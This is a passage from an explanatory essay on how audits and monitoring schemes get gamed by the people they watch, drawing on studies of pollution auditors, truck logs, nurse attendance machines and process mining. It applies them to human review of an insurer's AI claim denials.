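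Reviewers can also learn the rule. Once the fast reviewer knows about the five-second threshold, he can wait six seconds, and the test will find nothing, however many approvals it covers. The random sample keeps its 62% as long as the re-examination doesn't rely on the same timing data. If the auditor finds no nominal reviews among the 60 sampled, she can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 6% of the 10,000, or some 600, are nominal. That is a weak assurance, but a clean result from the timing test sets no limit at all once reviewers know the threshold.

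An organisation could do both, and use the random sample to check whether the automated test still works. If the sample keeps turning up nominal reviews that the software passed, somebody needs to change the rule.

### Changing the settings

People who control a rule don't even have to change their behaviour to pass it, unlike reviewers who have only learned it. In the early 2000s, researchers who wanted continuous auditing to succeed raised this objection, with several documented cases of collusion between managers and auditors in China in mind. They argued that continuous auditing may be even more vulnerable to such collusion than conventional auditing.

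Automated tests pass any record that meets their settings. Suppose the insurer's internal auditors set their software to flag every denial that a clinician upholds in under two minutes. It flags Dr Moreno's 94-second review of case 20618, along with several hundred others. The claims director asks the head of internal audit to deal with the alarms, and he lowers the threshold to 90 seconds. The software now passes case 20618 and most of the others. Nobody has altered a record, so every hash in the log is correct, and a report that the software tested 100% of reviews would be true.

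To hide poor reviews in an annual audit, an auditor would have to leave each one out of his report or describe it falsely, in working papers that colleagues might read, and do the same again the next year. With continuous auditing, he could change a single number and hide hundreds of cases before any other auditor saw them, and the change would keep hiding cases every day until somebody reversed it. Auditors who examine only the cases the system flags would have no routine occasion to notice.

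This is hard to police because honest auditors change thresholds all the time. Vasarhelyi expected organisations to find the right alarm levels through experience. The head of internal audit could say, perhaps correctly, that most of the two-minute alarms were false and were wasting his staff's time. The same change can be sensible maintenance or part of a fraud, depending on why he made it.

Part of the remedy is to audit the settings as well as the transactions. The second edition of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing* extends continuous auditing to logging, changes in IT configurations and controls that separate incompatible duties. This would work well against a claims manager who quietly edited the review software. It would help much less if the auditors were complicit, because they would receive the alarm.

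Sound settings would not stop every fraud either. CFO's *The Never Ending Audit* appeared in November 2002, the year the WorldCom accounting fraud came to light. It quotes Vasarhelyi, the person most closely associated with continuous auditing, as saying that "if management is really crooked, they'll do something [else] anyway." Continuous auditing is still useful, but a clean result does not prove that management is honest.

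### The black box log

The researchers who raised the collusion problem also proposed a remedy, which they called a *black box log* after aircraft flight recorders. Continuous auditing already runs on software, so the software could record the auditors' decisions, such as which tests they chose, how they set the thresholds and which alarms they dismissed. A third party would hold the record, which would be read-only. Managers monitor operations and auditors monitor managers, so the log would add a third layer of oversight, covering the auditors.

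At the insurer, the relevant entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 June 2026, 15:20:44 |
| Setting | Minimum review time before an alarm |
| Old value | 120 seconds |
| New value | 90 seconds |
| Changed by | Head of internal audit |
| Requested by | Claims director |
| Reason | "Too many false alarms" |

This would be a real help to an investigator, who might not know without the log that the threshold had ever been 120 seconds. She could apply the old threshold to the original event log and list every denial that passed only because of the change. A second clinician could then decide a random sample of those cases again. If most of the denials were sound, the reason in the log is probably true. If a third of them were wrong, the two managers would need to explain the change.

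The proposal was meant to answer the question of who guards the guards. Whether it does depends on how much the third party must be trusted. The keeper of a log needs less trust than a second auditor would, because keeping a file safe takes no judgement about health care or accounting. If the insurer also sends a daily hash of the file to its regulator, the keeper can't change old entries without risking exposure. Each added layer therefore needs less trust than the one below it, and people who want to hide something have to recruit at least one more person.

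But someone still has to read the log, and that takes judgement. The entry above gives a plausible reason for the change. To decide whether that reason was honest, the reader needs to know a lot about denied claims, false alarms and the people involved, so she is in effect auditing the audit. She could be careless or friendly with the insurer, so someone would need to check her too. The regress continues, although the next guard has better evidence than the last.

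The log also misses whatever the auditors do outside the software. If the two managers agree on a new threshold over lunch, the log will record the change but not the conversation. If they agree before the system goes live, the threshold will be 90 seconds from the first day and the log will show no change. An auditor can also leave the settings alone and dismiss alarms one at a time as "reviewed, no issue", and the log will show several hundred dismissals that look like ordinary work. Agreement before the system goes live is probably the most serious case for AI oversight, because outsiders have no accepted minimum time for reviewing a denial to compare with the initial threshold.

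A black box log seems to make collusion harder to carry out and easier to prove afterwards. It doesn't make the underlying tests more sensitive, so a poor test run by an honest auditor would be well documented but would still miss the same problems.

### Two retracted experiments

Supporters hoped that continuous auditing would change behaviour as well as detect problems, because people who expect a daily check might not try to cheat. For several years, the best-known laboratory evidence for this was *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring* (Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler, 2008). Journals have since retracted it and the team's 2010 paper, *Continuous monitoring and the status quo effect*.

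The 2008 paper reported an experiment with 72 experienced corporate managers. It varied whether monitoring was periodic or continuous, and whether the managers' bonuses depended on short-term or long-term results. According to the paper, continuous monitoring made managers with short-term bonuses less likely to manipulate earnings through business decisions, such as postponing spending. But it also made managers less willing to continue a risky but promising project, whichever bonus they had.

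In 2014 an investigation at Bentley University, where James Hunton had been a professor, concluded that he had fabricated data in two other papers and might have destroyed evidence. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 more papers. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* reports that the association cited the pattern of misconduct and the co-authors' inability to supply data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described. It found no evidence that the co-authors knew of or took part in his misconduct. According to Retraction Watch, the 2010 paper was retracted for the same reason, since Hunton had collected the data himself and nobody else could vouch for it. By then he had 37 retractions.

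The continuous monitoring experiments can't be used as evidence either way because nobody can rule out that they were fabricated, although nobody has shown that they were.

The claims that experiments show continuous monitoring reduces earnings manipulation by managers, and that it makes managers too cautious about worthwhile risks, now need other support. Both circulated for years before the retractions, so readers who find either in a guide or literature review should check its source. Barr-Pulliam, writing after the retractions, cites the accounting firm PwC and the AICPA, a professional body, for the idea that continuous auditing reduces opportunism by managers. Both organizations have an interest in auditing, and their publications are not experiments. The claim about excessive caution has even weaker support, because none of the later experiments below tested it.

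### When frequent checks reveal a weak test

In *When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?*, part of his doctoral research at the University of Pittsburgh, George Gonzalez (2012) ran two experiments in which participants could repeatedly gain by misreporting. He varied whether the audit was continuous or periodic, whether a person or a computer detected the fraud, and whether participants heard about the findings face to face or through a computer. He measured how much opportunity for fraud participants thought they had and how often they committed it when they stood to benefit.

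Participants saw less opportunity for fraud under a continuous audit than under a periodic one when detection was likely. When detection was unlikely, they saw more opportunity under the continuous audit.

This could happen because frequent checks let the reviewer learn about the check, as well as letting the auditor learn about the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer at the organisation with 10,000 approvals is tempted to stop reading files, and the automated test has the 5% sensitivity used above. If she approves ten files without reading them, the chance that none raises an alarm is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With daily results, she knows within a fortnight that she has probably got away with it. With an annual audit, she would have to wait until the following year to learn anything, and might keep reading the files in the meantime.

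Gonzalez predicted that differences in perceived opportunity would lead to differences in actual fraud, but he reports in the dissertation's abstract that they did not. He suspects that he made cheating too easy to excuse. The instructions used neutral language and avoided words such as "fraud" and "dishonesty", so participants may have felt that misreporting was just part of the game.

This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and there are others. People may notice small differences in risk without acting on them, or the experiments may have been too small or too noisy to detect a real effect. The executive summary goes further than the data when it warns that continuous auditing may increase fraud risk in some cases, because the experiments found only that *perceived opportunity* increased in some cases.

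Gonzalez later studied the question with Vicky Hoffman, who had chaired his dissertation committee, and they published the research in an auditing journal as *Continuous auditing's effectiveness as a fraud deterrent* (Gonzalez and Hoffman, 2018). According to Barr-Pulliam's summary of two papers by the pair, prompt notices of exceptions improved compliance but also revealed where the software was weak, and managers became more inclined to commit fraud in those areas. If his summary is right, the later work found the effect on behaviour that was missing in 2012.

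Both versions therefore report that a weak continuous audit can look worse than a periodic one to the person being audited, but only the later version links this perception to what people did. A positive result after an earlier failure deserves some caution until another team repeats it. The published experiments may simply have been better, since Gonzalez said in 2012 that he planned to make the stigma of fraud more salient. The finding still matters for AI oversight, because automated checks on review logs are likely to be poor at recognising a nominal review. An insurer that runs such checks every day is probably in the condition where Gonzalez found continuous auditing least effective.

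His experiments also suggest an easy improvement. In 2012 he found moderate support for the prediction that people feel more discomfort when they hear about a problem face to face than when they hear about it through a computer. Whether a person or a computer had found the problem made no difference to perceived opportunity. According to Barr-Pulliam's summary of the later work, fraud was lowest when a computer detected the discrepancy and a person delivered the news. The insurer could let software select suspicious reviews and have a senior clinician talk to Dr Moreno about them, which may well be more effective than an automatic email.

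### What internal auditors expect

Gonzalez studied the people who might cheat, while Barr-Pulliam questioned the auditors. His experiment did not test whether continuous auditing helps auditors find manipulation, though it is easy to misread that way.

He recruited 188 practising internal auditors, who averaged about 12 years' experience. Each read a case about a furniture manufacturer and imagined being a manager in its internal audit department, in charge of reviewing one division. The division's vice president would miss his profit target, and so lose his annual bonus, unless he manipulated the figures. The auditors rated from 1 to 10 how likely he was to do it. They also answered yes or no to whether they would report the manipulation if they identified it.

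The cases differed mainly in whether software audited the division continuously or auditors visited every three years, and in whether separate staff did the auditing and the consulting or one department did both. The second difference matters because most companies build their continuous auditing tools in-house, often with help from their internal auditors, who may then use the same tools to audit.

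The auditors thought manipulation least likely when the company had both continuous auditing and separate roles. Separate roles also made them more likely to say they would report manipulation. Continuous auditing had no such effect across the whole sample. It did make them more likely to say they would report manipulation that involved real business decisions, such as cutting spending, but not manipulation of accounting estimates, such as the allowance for customers who won't pay. A summary for the Wisconsin School of Business describes both continuous auditing and separate roles as making reporting more likely, which is true only for business decisions.

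These are auditors' opinions about a fictional executive. They show that professionals believe continuous auditing deters managers. That belief may be well founded, but nobody in the experiment manipulated anything or had to detect manipulation. The willingness to report is also hypothetical. Ticking "yes" in an online questionnaire carries no risk, whereas a real auditor might be reporting on someone who can influence her career.

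The two audits being compared also differed in several ways at once. The continuous audit was automated, reported its findings to management immediately and had given the division a clean result the day before. The periodic audit took place once every three years, reported after a delay and had given its clean result the year before. If the auditors trusted the continuous audit more, this could be because of its frequency, its automation or its more recent result. An insurer therefore can't use this experiment to decide whether to automate its checks or just do them more often.

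Barr-Pulliam's interest in separate roles bears on the problem of settings even if everyone is honest, because the head of internal audit who picked 90 seconds may sincerely believe that it is enough. Barr-Pulliam recounts a 1985 experiment in which Plumlee had internal auditors design a control system and then review either their own design or another. Those who reviewed their own work judged the controls to be stronger and the faults less serious. Church and Schneider found no significant effect of this kind in 1992, but Brody and Kaplan's 1996 experiment on budgets supported Plumlee. The evidence is mixed, but it gives some reason to have one person choose the alarm threshold and another decide whether it works.

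External auditors also seem to find continuous auditing persuasive. In research by Malaescu and Sutton that Barr-Pulliam describes, they relied more on a company's internal auditors when those auditors used continuous auditing. They also planned fewer hours of their own work if the company had no serious control weakness the year before. Davidson and colleagues found that external auditors relied more on outsourced internal auditors than on in-house ones when the audits were periodic, but treated the two alike when they were continuous. Trusting better tests more is reasonable, whoever runs them, but it means that loosening a threshold could weaken the internal checks and also leave fewer external ones, since external auditors may cut back when the internal checks look thorough.

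### Employees under continuous auditing

*The Effects of Continuous Auditing and COVID-19 on Employees' Likelihood of Complying*, by Eulerich, López Kasper and Sofla, tested whether conscientious people would comply with internal controls more than others, and whether the type of audit changed this. The experiment collected responses from 125 sales professionals and varied the type of audit and whether the company was in a crisis. Conscientiousness mattered more in a crisis, but it did not interact with continuous auditing. The experiment therefore found no sign that continuous auditing works especially well on careless employees, whom an organisation would most like to influence. As with Barr-Pulliam's auditors, it measured what people expected to happen, not what they did.

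Short experiments may also miss effects that take time to appear. Barr-Pulliam's participants spent about 15 minutes on the task. The American Accounting Association's *Patience is Key*, a summary of more recent research, emphasises that continuous auditing helps to reduce financial risk and improve internal controls, but only gradually. The harm could also be gradual, because employees need time to discover which shortcuts the software will pass, and a participant who uses the system once has no chance to learn them.

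## Field studies of self-reports, hired auditors and automatic records

People at work, unlike participants in a short experiment, have months to adapt to how they are recorded, and their pay or promotion may depend on the record. Researchers in accounting, pollution control, trucking and public health have studied such records in use. Most could compare the records with something the people keeping them did not control, such as a satellite measurement or a surprise visit. Signed reports were often badly wrong when the signer had reason to please the organisation under review, though a trial in India made them far more accurate without automation. Automation made it harder to change numbers before they reached the reader, but people found ways to change what the instruments measured or to leave gaps in the record.

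### Companies' statements about their own controls

Since November 2004, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required managers of US listed companies to issue a statement much like the claims director's. They report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting are effective, and they must disclose any *material weakness*, the most serious category of fault. Outsiders can rarely check these reports, because they don't know which companies really have weak controls.

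Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, avoided this problem by studying only companies that later restated their accounts (corrected figures they had already published) and whose errors resulted from weak controls. Every company in the sample therefore had a weakness that it should have disclosed at the time. They report that 32.4% did. The rest said their controls were effective, and their auditors generally agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness fell over time.

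A follow-up study, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015), covers companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to the American Accounting Association, 134 of the 659 companies had reported material weaknesses before the restatement. Of the other 525, 314 admitted afterwards that weaknesses had existed. So 448 companies acknowledged weak controls at some point, and 30% of them did so before the restatement, when it could still serve as a warning. The two studies cover overlapping years and probably many of the same companies, so the second figure does not independently confirm the first.

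The one-third figure is the share of serious weaknesses that the statements reported among companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, not the share of all periodic attestations that are right. The sample leaves out companies that found a weakness, disclosed it and fixed their books before publishing an error, which makes attestation look worse than it is. It also leaves out companies with weak controls and wrong accounts that nobody discovered, which makes attestation look better. Rice and Weber say it is unclear whether their results extend to weaknesses that don't lead to a restatement. Some managers may also have honestly missed a problem that was obvious only in hindsight.

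Honest ignorance doesn't explain the whole pattern. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they needed to raise outside capital or paid their auditors more for non-audit work. They were more likely to disclose one if they had recently changed auditors or managers. A new manager can blame a weakness on her predecessor, so a claims director who arrived in May might be more candid than the one who designed the review process.

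Candour may also put managers at risk. Rice and colleagues found that their results fit the explanation that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. Global Compliance News headlined its 2015 article *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire*. Rice and colleagues concluded that enforcement by regulators and private lawsuits was unlikely to give companies a strong reason to comply. Similarly, if the insurer's director writes that some reviews looked hurried, and a patient later sues over a wrong denial, her own statement will show that she knew about the problem.

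### Changing who hires the auditor

The obvious remedy for unreliable self-reports is an outside audit. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the plant's emissions and sent an annual report to the regulator. Auditors could lose their licences for filing inaccurate reports, and plants that broke the rules could lose their electricity.

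These penalties did not make the reports accurate. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their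 readings matched those of the college staff, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the colleges also visited plants that had stayed under the old system. The auditors had reported that airborne dust was within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, almost three-quarters, were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

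Across all the pollutants, the results were as follows:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Illegal readings that the auditors passed as legal | About 65% | About 14% |

The last row follows from the other two if auditors seldom reported a legal reading as illegal. On that assumption, auditors disclosed about 35% of violations under the old system and about 86% under the reformed one. The 35% is close to the share of weaknesses that American companies disclosed, probably by coincidence, and both shares are low.

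Duflo and colleagues could check whether the improvement came from better firms taking the better-paid work, because 15 of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. The same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the legal limit at a reformed plant than at one that had hired it directly. The reports were still annual, used the same form and covered the same pollutants. This is strong evidence that periodic attestation isn't inherently unreliable, because its accuracy changed so much when the signer's incentives changed.

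It is less clear how much of this was due to who paid the auditor, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They think that the parts depended on one another. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work. Repeat measurements alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because plants would still choose whom to hire. Two comparisons give some hints about the separate parts, though both are outside the randomised design. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors also seemed to report more truthfully at plants under the old system after the colleges had recently checked one of their clients. These comparisons suggest that an insurer shouldn't expect much from a centrally paid auditor whose work nobody repeats.

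More truthful reports also led to cleaner plants. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at around $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year under either system. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have become as friendly with the auditors as the auditors had been with the plants.

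### Taking the numbers out of local hands

China's government also had trouble with pollution reports and responded by automating them. Local officials' careers depended partly on meeting targets for clean air, and local environmental bureaus collected the air-quality readings. The central government didn't check these numbers, so a bureau could leave out a smoggy afternoon or write down a lower figure. Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the monitoring stations to a network that sent their readings to Beijing and the public in real time. The system also automatically compared readings from neighbouring stations and raised an alert when they disagreed.

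Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities around the day each city switched to automatic monitoring. Reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, but satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. The average after automation was 99.5, so the earlier reports had been about a third too low. The higher readings persisted over the following year.

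Cities had some freedom to choose when to switch, and a city with something to hide might have switched just as its air was improving. Among the 84 cities that switched on the official deadline, Greenstone and colleagues found an even larger jump, of 57 micrograms. Stations in the network also had to record more hours a day, but this stricter rule could not by itself account for the jump.

The rise was statistically clear in 33 of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, so many cities may have reported honestly. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger rises. Officials also seem to have lied selectively. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, while reported nitrogen dioxide, which mattered much less, rose by only 6%.

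The stations used the same PM10 instruments before and after the switch, but the switch changed who could handle the readings between the instrument and the central government. An audit trail written by software can still be altered before it reaches a regulator. If the insurer's review software logs every decision, but the claims department exports the log to a spreadsheet each quarter, tidies it and sends it to the regulator, the department is in the same position as a Chinese environmental bureau before the switch. To get the benefit of automation, the regulator would have to receive the log directly. She would also need some equivalent of the automatic comparison between neighbouring stations, which was introduced with the Chinese network and may account for part of its success.

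Better readings can also change officials' behavior. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of the same rollout of monitors, found that the monitors led officials to act against more local firms and to choose their targets better, and that pollution fell. This is evidence against the idea that officials respond to monitoring only by gaming it.

Some of them still looked for a way around the new system. Cities could no longer edit the readings, but the monitors needed maintenance, which the government assigned to outside firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, found that cities signed other contracts with the firms that ran their monitors, and that pollution readings dropped around the time of signing. Officials aged 58 and older, who had poor chances of promotion, showed no such increase in contracts.

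A simpler tactic is to switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested for this in the United States by comparing gaps in monitoring records with local governments' public warnings of bad air. If a monitor breaks down by accident, its failures shouldn't cluster on days when officials expect high pollution. One case was a Jersey City monitor that people suspected somebody had shut down deliberately during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam of 2013. An auditor could apply the same test to the insurer by checking whether the review log fails more often on days when the queue of denials is longest.

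### Measuring one day in six

Accurate readings can also mislead if people know the measurement schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day, because daily measurement costs about twice as much. It publishes the calendar a year in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study the air near sites that measured pollution only one day in six. Near 1,193 such sites between 2001 and 2013, the air contained 1.6% more particles on unmeasured days than on measured ones. He found no such gap near sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a six-day site shut down. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and nearly disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

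Someone was evidently cutting pollution on the days when it was measured. Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate this, since individual factories don't usually know how close the county is to the limit. Cities were about 10% more likely on measured days to issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined, so warnings probably explain only a small part of the drop in pollution.

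Each reading was accurate for the day it was taken, and a hash chain built from the readings would have been valid, but the sample was unrepresentative because the people being measured knew the schedule. Measuring more often helps. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, though Zou found signs that even this schedule could be gamed. An unpredictable schedule would also help. The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, but the auditors did not know which ones would be repeated.

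A distortion of 1.6% is tiny compared with the Chinese one. The two countries differ in many ways, and changing a number is also much easier than cleaning a county's air for a day. Clinicians, however, can easily review claims more carefully for a short period. If they know that internal audit always examines the last week of the quarter, they can read every file that week and skim for the other twelve.

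### Electronic logs in trucks

American law limits the hours that truck drivers may work, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks. On 18 December 2017 the Department of Transportation began to require nearly all trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. The department had estimated that the change would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

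Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with records of four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. They compared smaller carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule should have affected those eight very little.

Truck drivers obeyed the limits on hours more often after electronic logging devices (ELDs) became mandatory. Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that violations fell by 43% among carriers with a single truck. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article by the researchers in MH&L News, reports that the most serious violations across the industry fell by roughly 36% soon after the rule took effect, and by more than 50% under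 strict enforcement. Safety+Health's *Study questions whether FMCSA’s ELD mandate for truckers ‘has improved safety’* reports that inspectors could order a driver without a device off the road from April 2018.

The same single-truck carriers had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. Drivers who earn more by covering more miles probably had to drive faster once they could no longer work longer than the rules allowed. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a term from criminology for crime that moves elsewhere when police watch one place.

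The three results are not equally certain. Inspectors judge a driver's hours mainly from his log, so some of the 43% could come from drivers who logged driving as rest. The result on unsafe driving doesn't have this problem, because an inspector or police officer can see unsafe driving without the device. The evidence on crashes is the least certain. It covers less than nine months after the rule began, and a carrier with one truck may differ from a very large fleet in other ways that affect its crash rate. This evidence is enough to conclude that the promised safety benefit did not appear quickly, but not that the devices caused any deaths.

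Money isn't the only reason people neglect what nobody monitors. In the field experiment *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of them for mistakes. Accuracy improved only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but the monitored students became substantially less punctual whatever the penalty. About 10% of all participants stole, and monitoring didn't change that. The researchers attribute the lateness to workers retaliating when an employer shows distrust. Students in a short-term job have little to lose by turning up late, so a clinician with a career to protect might react less strongly, or in ways that are harder to notice.

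### Excused absences

People can also weaken a monitoring scheme over several months, as happened in Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Nurses there were supposed to staff small government health centres six days a week, but an earlier survey had found the centres closed 56% of the time. In 2006 the district administration and Seva Mandir, a local charity, began to monitor some of the nurses with machines that stamped the date and time. Each machine had a password and a locked case. The nurse had to sign and stamp a register on the wall three times a day. A nurse who was absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month was to lose pay for each absence, and she faced suspension if it happened again.

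Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo (2008) evaluated the scheme in a randomised experiment, reported in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*. The machines monitored the nurse on Mondays at 33 single-nurse centres, and another 39 such centres had no machine. Field officers made surprise visits to both groups and photographed the centre, with the nurse if they could find her. In the first six months, they found 59% of monitored nurses at work on Mondays, compared with 30% of the others. Over the next eight months, the figure was 43% in each group. By July 2007, monitored nurses were less likely to be present than unmonitored ones.

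Nurses stamped in on fewer days, but the official records showed no matching rise in absences because the missing days were recorded under two other categories. One was "machine problems", and some machines looked as though somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp, and she could get a new one only if she was at the centre to meet the repairer, so she could avoid monitoring by staying away.

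The other category was "exempt days", when a nurse had official duties elsewhere, which her supervisors were supposed to verify. Banerjee and colleagues asked the health administration for its list of exempt days, but officials would not share one. The researchers could confirm that the number of official meetings had not grown. The increase was in surveys and immunisation rounds, where nobody could check whether the nurse had gone. They concluded that the administration had undermined its own scheme. Health officials could hardly refuse an order from the head of the district, but they also heard the nurses' complaints, and generous exemptions let them satisfy both the district head and the nurses.

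The machines recorded the stamps properly, and the charity's monthly reports showed the exemptions rising. The scheme failed because the people who could grant exemptions did not want to enforce it. Seva Mandir had much better results with the teachers in its own schools. Innovations for Poverty Action describes how the charity gave each teacher a camera with a tamper-proof clock and paid them by the number of days on which the photographs showed them with students. Absence fell by half, from about 40%. The charity employed these teachers itself, and no outside supervisor could excuse them. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* also concludes that supervisors with any discretion over the incentives will quickly undermine them.

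Even while attendance was high, the nurses didn't treat more patients. Field officers usually found fewer than one patient at an open centre. People may have given up on the public clinics long before, or not wanted the care they offered. The stamps were good evidence that a nurse was in the building, but not that she was providing the health care the district had hoped for.

### From pollution to judgement

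No satellite or other instrument can check whether an insurer was right to deny a claim. Two careful clinicians could disagree about whether the patient in case 20618 needed inpatient rehabilitation, whereas an engineer who measures dust twice can expect similar results. The insurer could count how many denials patients overturn on appeal, but many patients with a good case never appeal, so a low count would not show that the denials were right.

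The closest equivalent to the Gujarat visits is for a second clinician to decide a random fifth of the cases again, without seeing the first decision. Careful clinicians sometimes disagree, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose they disagree about 10% of the insurer's denials. Of 1,200 repeated decisions in a quarter, about 120 would differ for that reason alone. If reviews done in name only raised the rate to 15%, about 180 would differ, far more than chance could plausibly explain, and the insurer would know that something was wrong with the department.

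It would be much less reliable for judging one reviewer. If Dr Moreno made 300 of the quarter's decisions, a second clinician would repeat about 60 of them. A careful reviewer should expect six disagreements and a reviewer at the 15% rate nine, but the careful reviewer would have nine or more about one time in seven. Tying reviewers' pay to a quarterly match rate, as the Gujarat trial did with its auditors, would therefore punish many careful clinicians and might teach the rest to guess what the second clinician will say.

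Other parts of the Gujarat and Udaipur schemes don't require a physical quantity to measure. The regulator herself could choose the second clinician and draw the sample from a log sent directly to her. The insurer could publish how many cases its staff mark as "reviewed on paper" or "system unavailable". If that number rises while the number of unreviewed denials stays at zero, someone should visit the department.

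The Chinese success is the hardest to transfer. The instruments there measured what the government wanted to know, so protecting their readings from local officials solved most of the problem. The insurer's software measures clicks and minutes, which are only indirect evidence of a good decision, just as a driver's hours are only indirect evidence of a safe journey. An automatic log should make false claims about names and times rarer. But if the insurer disciplines everyone who decides a case in under two minutes, it can be more confident of getting slower decisions than better ones.

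## Comparing the record of a check with the check itself

Researchers in auditing who study companies' event logs are mostly enthusiastic about them, because the logs have exposed rule violations that human auditors missed. Medical researchers who watch nurses and surgeons at work are more sceptical, because staff often do much less checking than their records suggest. These findings are compatible, because logs are good evidence that somebody skipped a step, took it in the wrong order or had no authority to take it, but poor evidence of whether anyone paid attention.

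### Reconstructing an invoice

*Process mining* is a set of methods for working out from event logs how people in an organisation actually carry out a task. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, explain it with an invoice from AT&T for internet services. An auditor who opens the finished invoice sees a posting date of 10 February 2010, an amount of $120 and two signatures, one of them John's. The event log adds its history:

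| Time | Employee | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February, 8:23 | Mike | Enters the invoice for $100, with a posting date of 10 February |
| 12 February, 8:43 | John | Changes the amount from $100 to $120 |
| 12 February, 8:44 | John | Signs the invoice |

The auditor can now see that Mike backdated the invoice by two days and that John raised the amount by 20% one minute before he signed. Both changes could be innocent, since AT&T may have corrected its bill. But the auditor knows what to ask John, which the invoice alone would not have shown.

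Employees enter the posting date and the amount, while the software adds the timestamps and user names. Jans and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who makes an entry at lunchtime, when few coworkers are around, and gives a false time for it. The log would still contain the actual time.

Reconstructing thousands of purchases takes more preparation. The auditor must decide which activities belong to the process and what counts as one case, which could be an invoice, an order or a single line of an order. Jans and colleagues chose the order line because the system they studied linked signatures to whole orders but payments to single lines. Assembling the data from many tables into a usable log took considerable manual work.

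These choices affect what an auditor can find. If the insurer treated each denial letter as a case, its analysis would leave out every claim on which a clinician overturned the AI, because those patients never received a denial letter. The auditor could not tell how often clinicians disagree with the system. Treating each AI recommendation as a case would include those claims.

### Breaches that the auditors missed

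Jans and colleagues tried the method on purchasing data from a multinational financial services firm in Europe. Staff there would create an order, sign it, release it, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and pay. The most common sequence, which accounted for 3,066 of the 10,000 order lines, omitted the goods receipt, a step staff could make optional for an order. Eight sequences covered 91% of the lines.

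The researchers then tested specific rules. Every payment came after an invoice with the same reference number, and the person who signed an order was never the person who released it. But in 21 cases, the same employee released the order and recorded the arrival of the goods. Companies separate these two jobs because someone who does both could confirm a delivery that never happened and have the company pay for it. There is no sign that anyone at this firm did so, but its software did not enforce the separation.

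A manager who had read only the written policy could have signed, in good faith, a statement that the duties were separate. A random sample would probably not have revealed her mistake. If all 21 cases were among the 10,000 lines, a sample of 60 would have had about a 12% chance of including at least one.

In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (2014), the same three researchers compared process mining with an ordinary audit of purchasing at a global bank. Using process mining, they found many transactions that they thought an auditor should know about, including payments without approval, violations of segregation of duties and breaches of the bank's procedures. The bank's internal auditors had missed these transactions when examining the same data with conventional methods.

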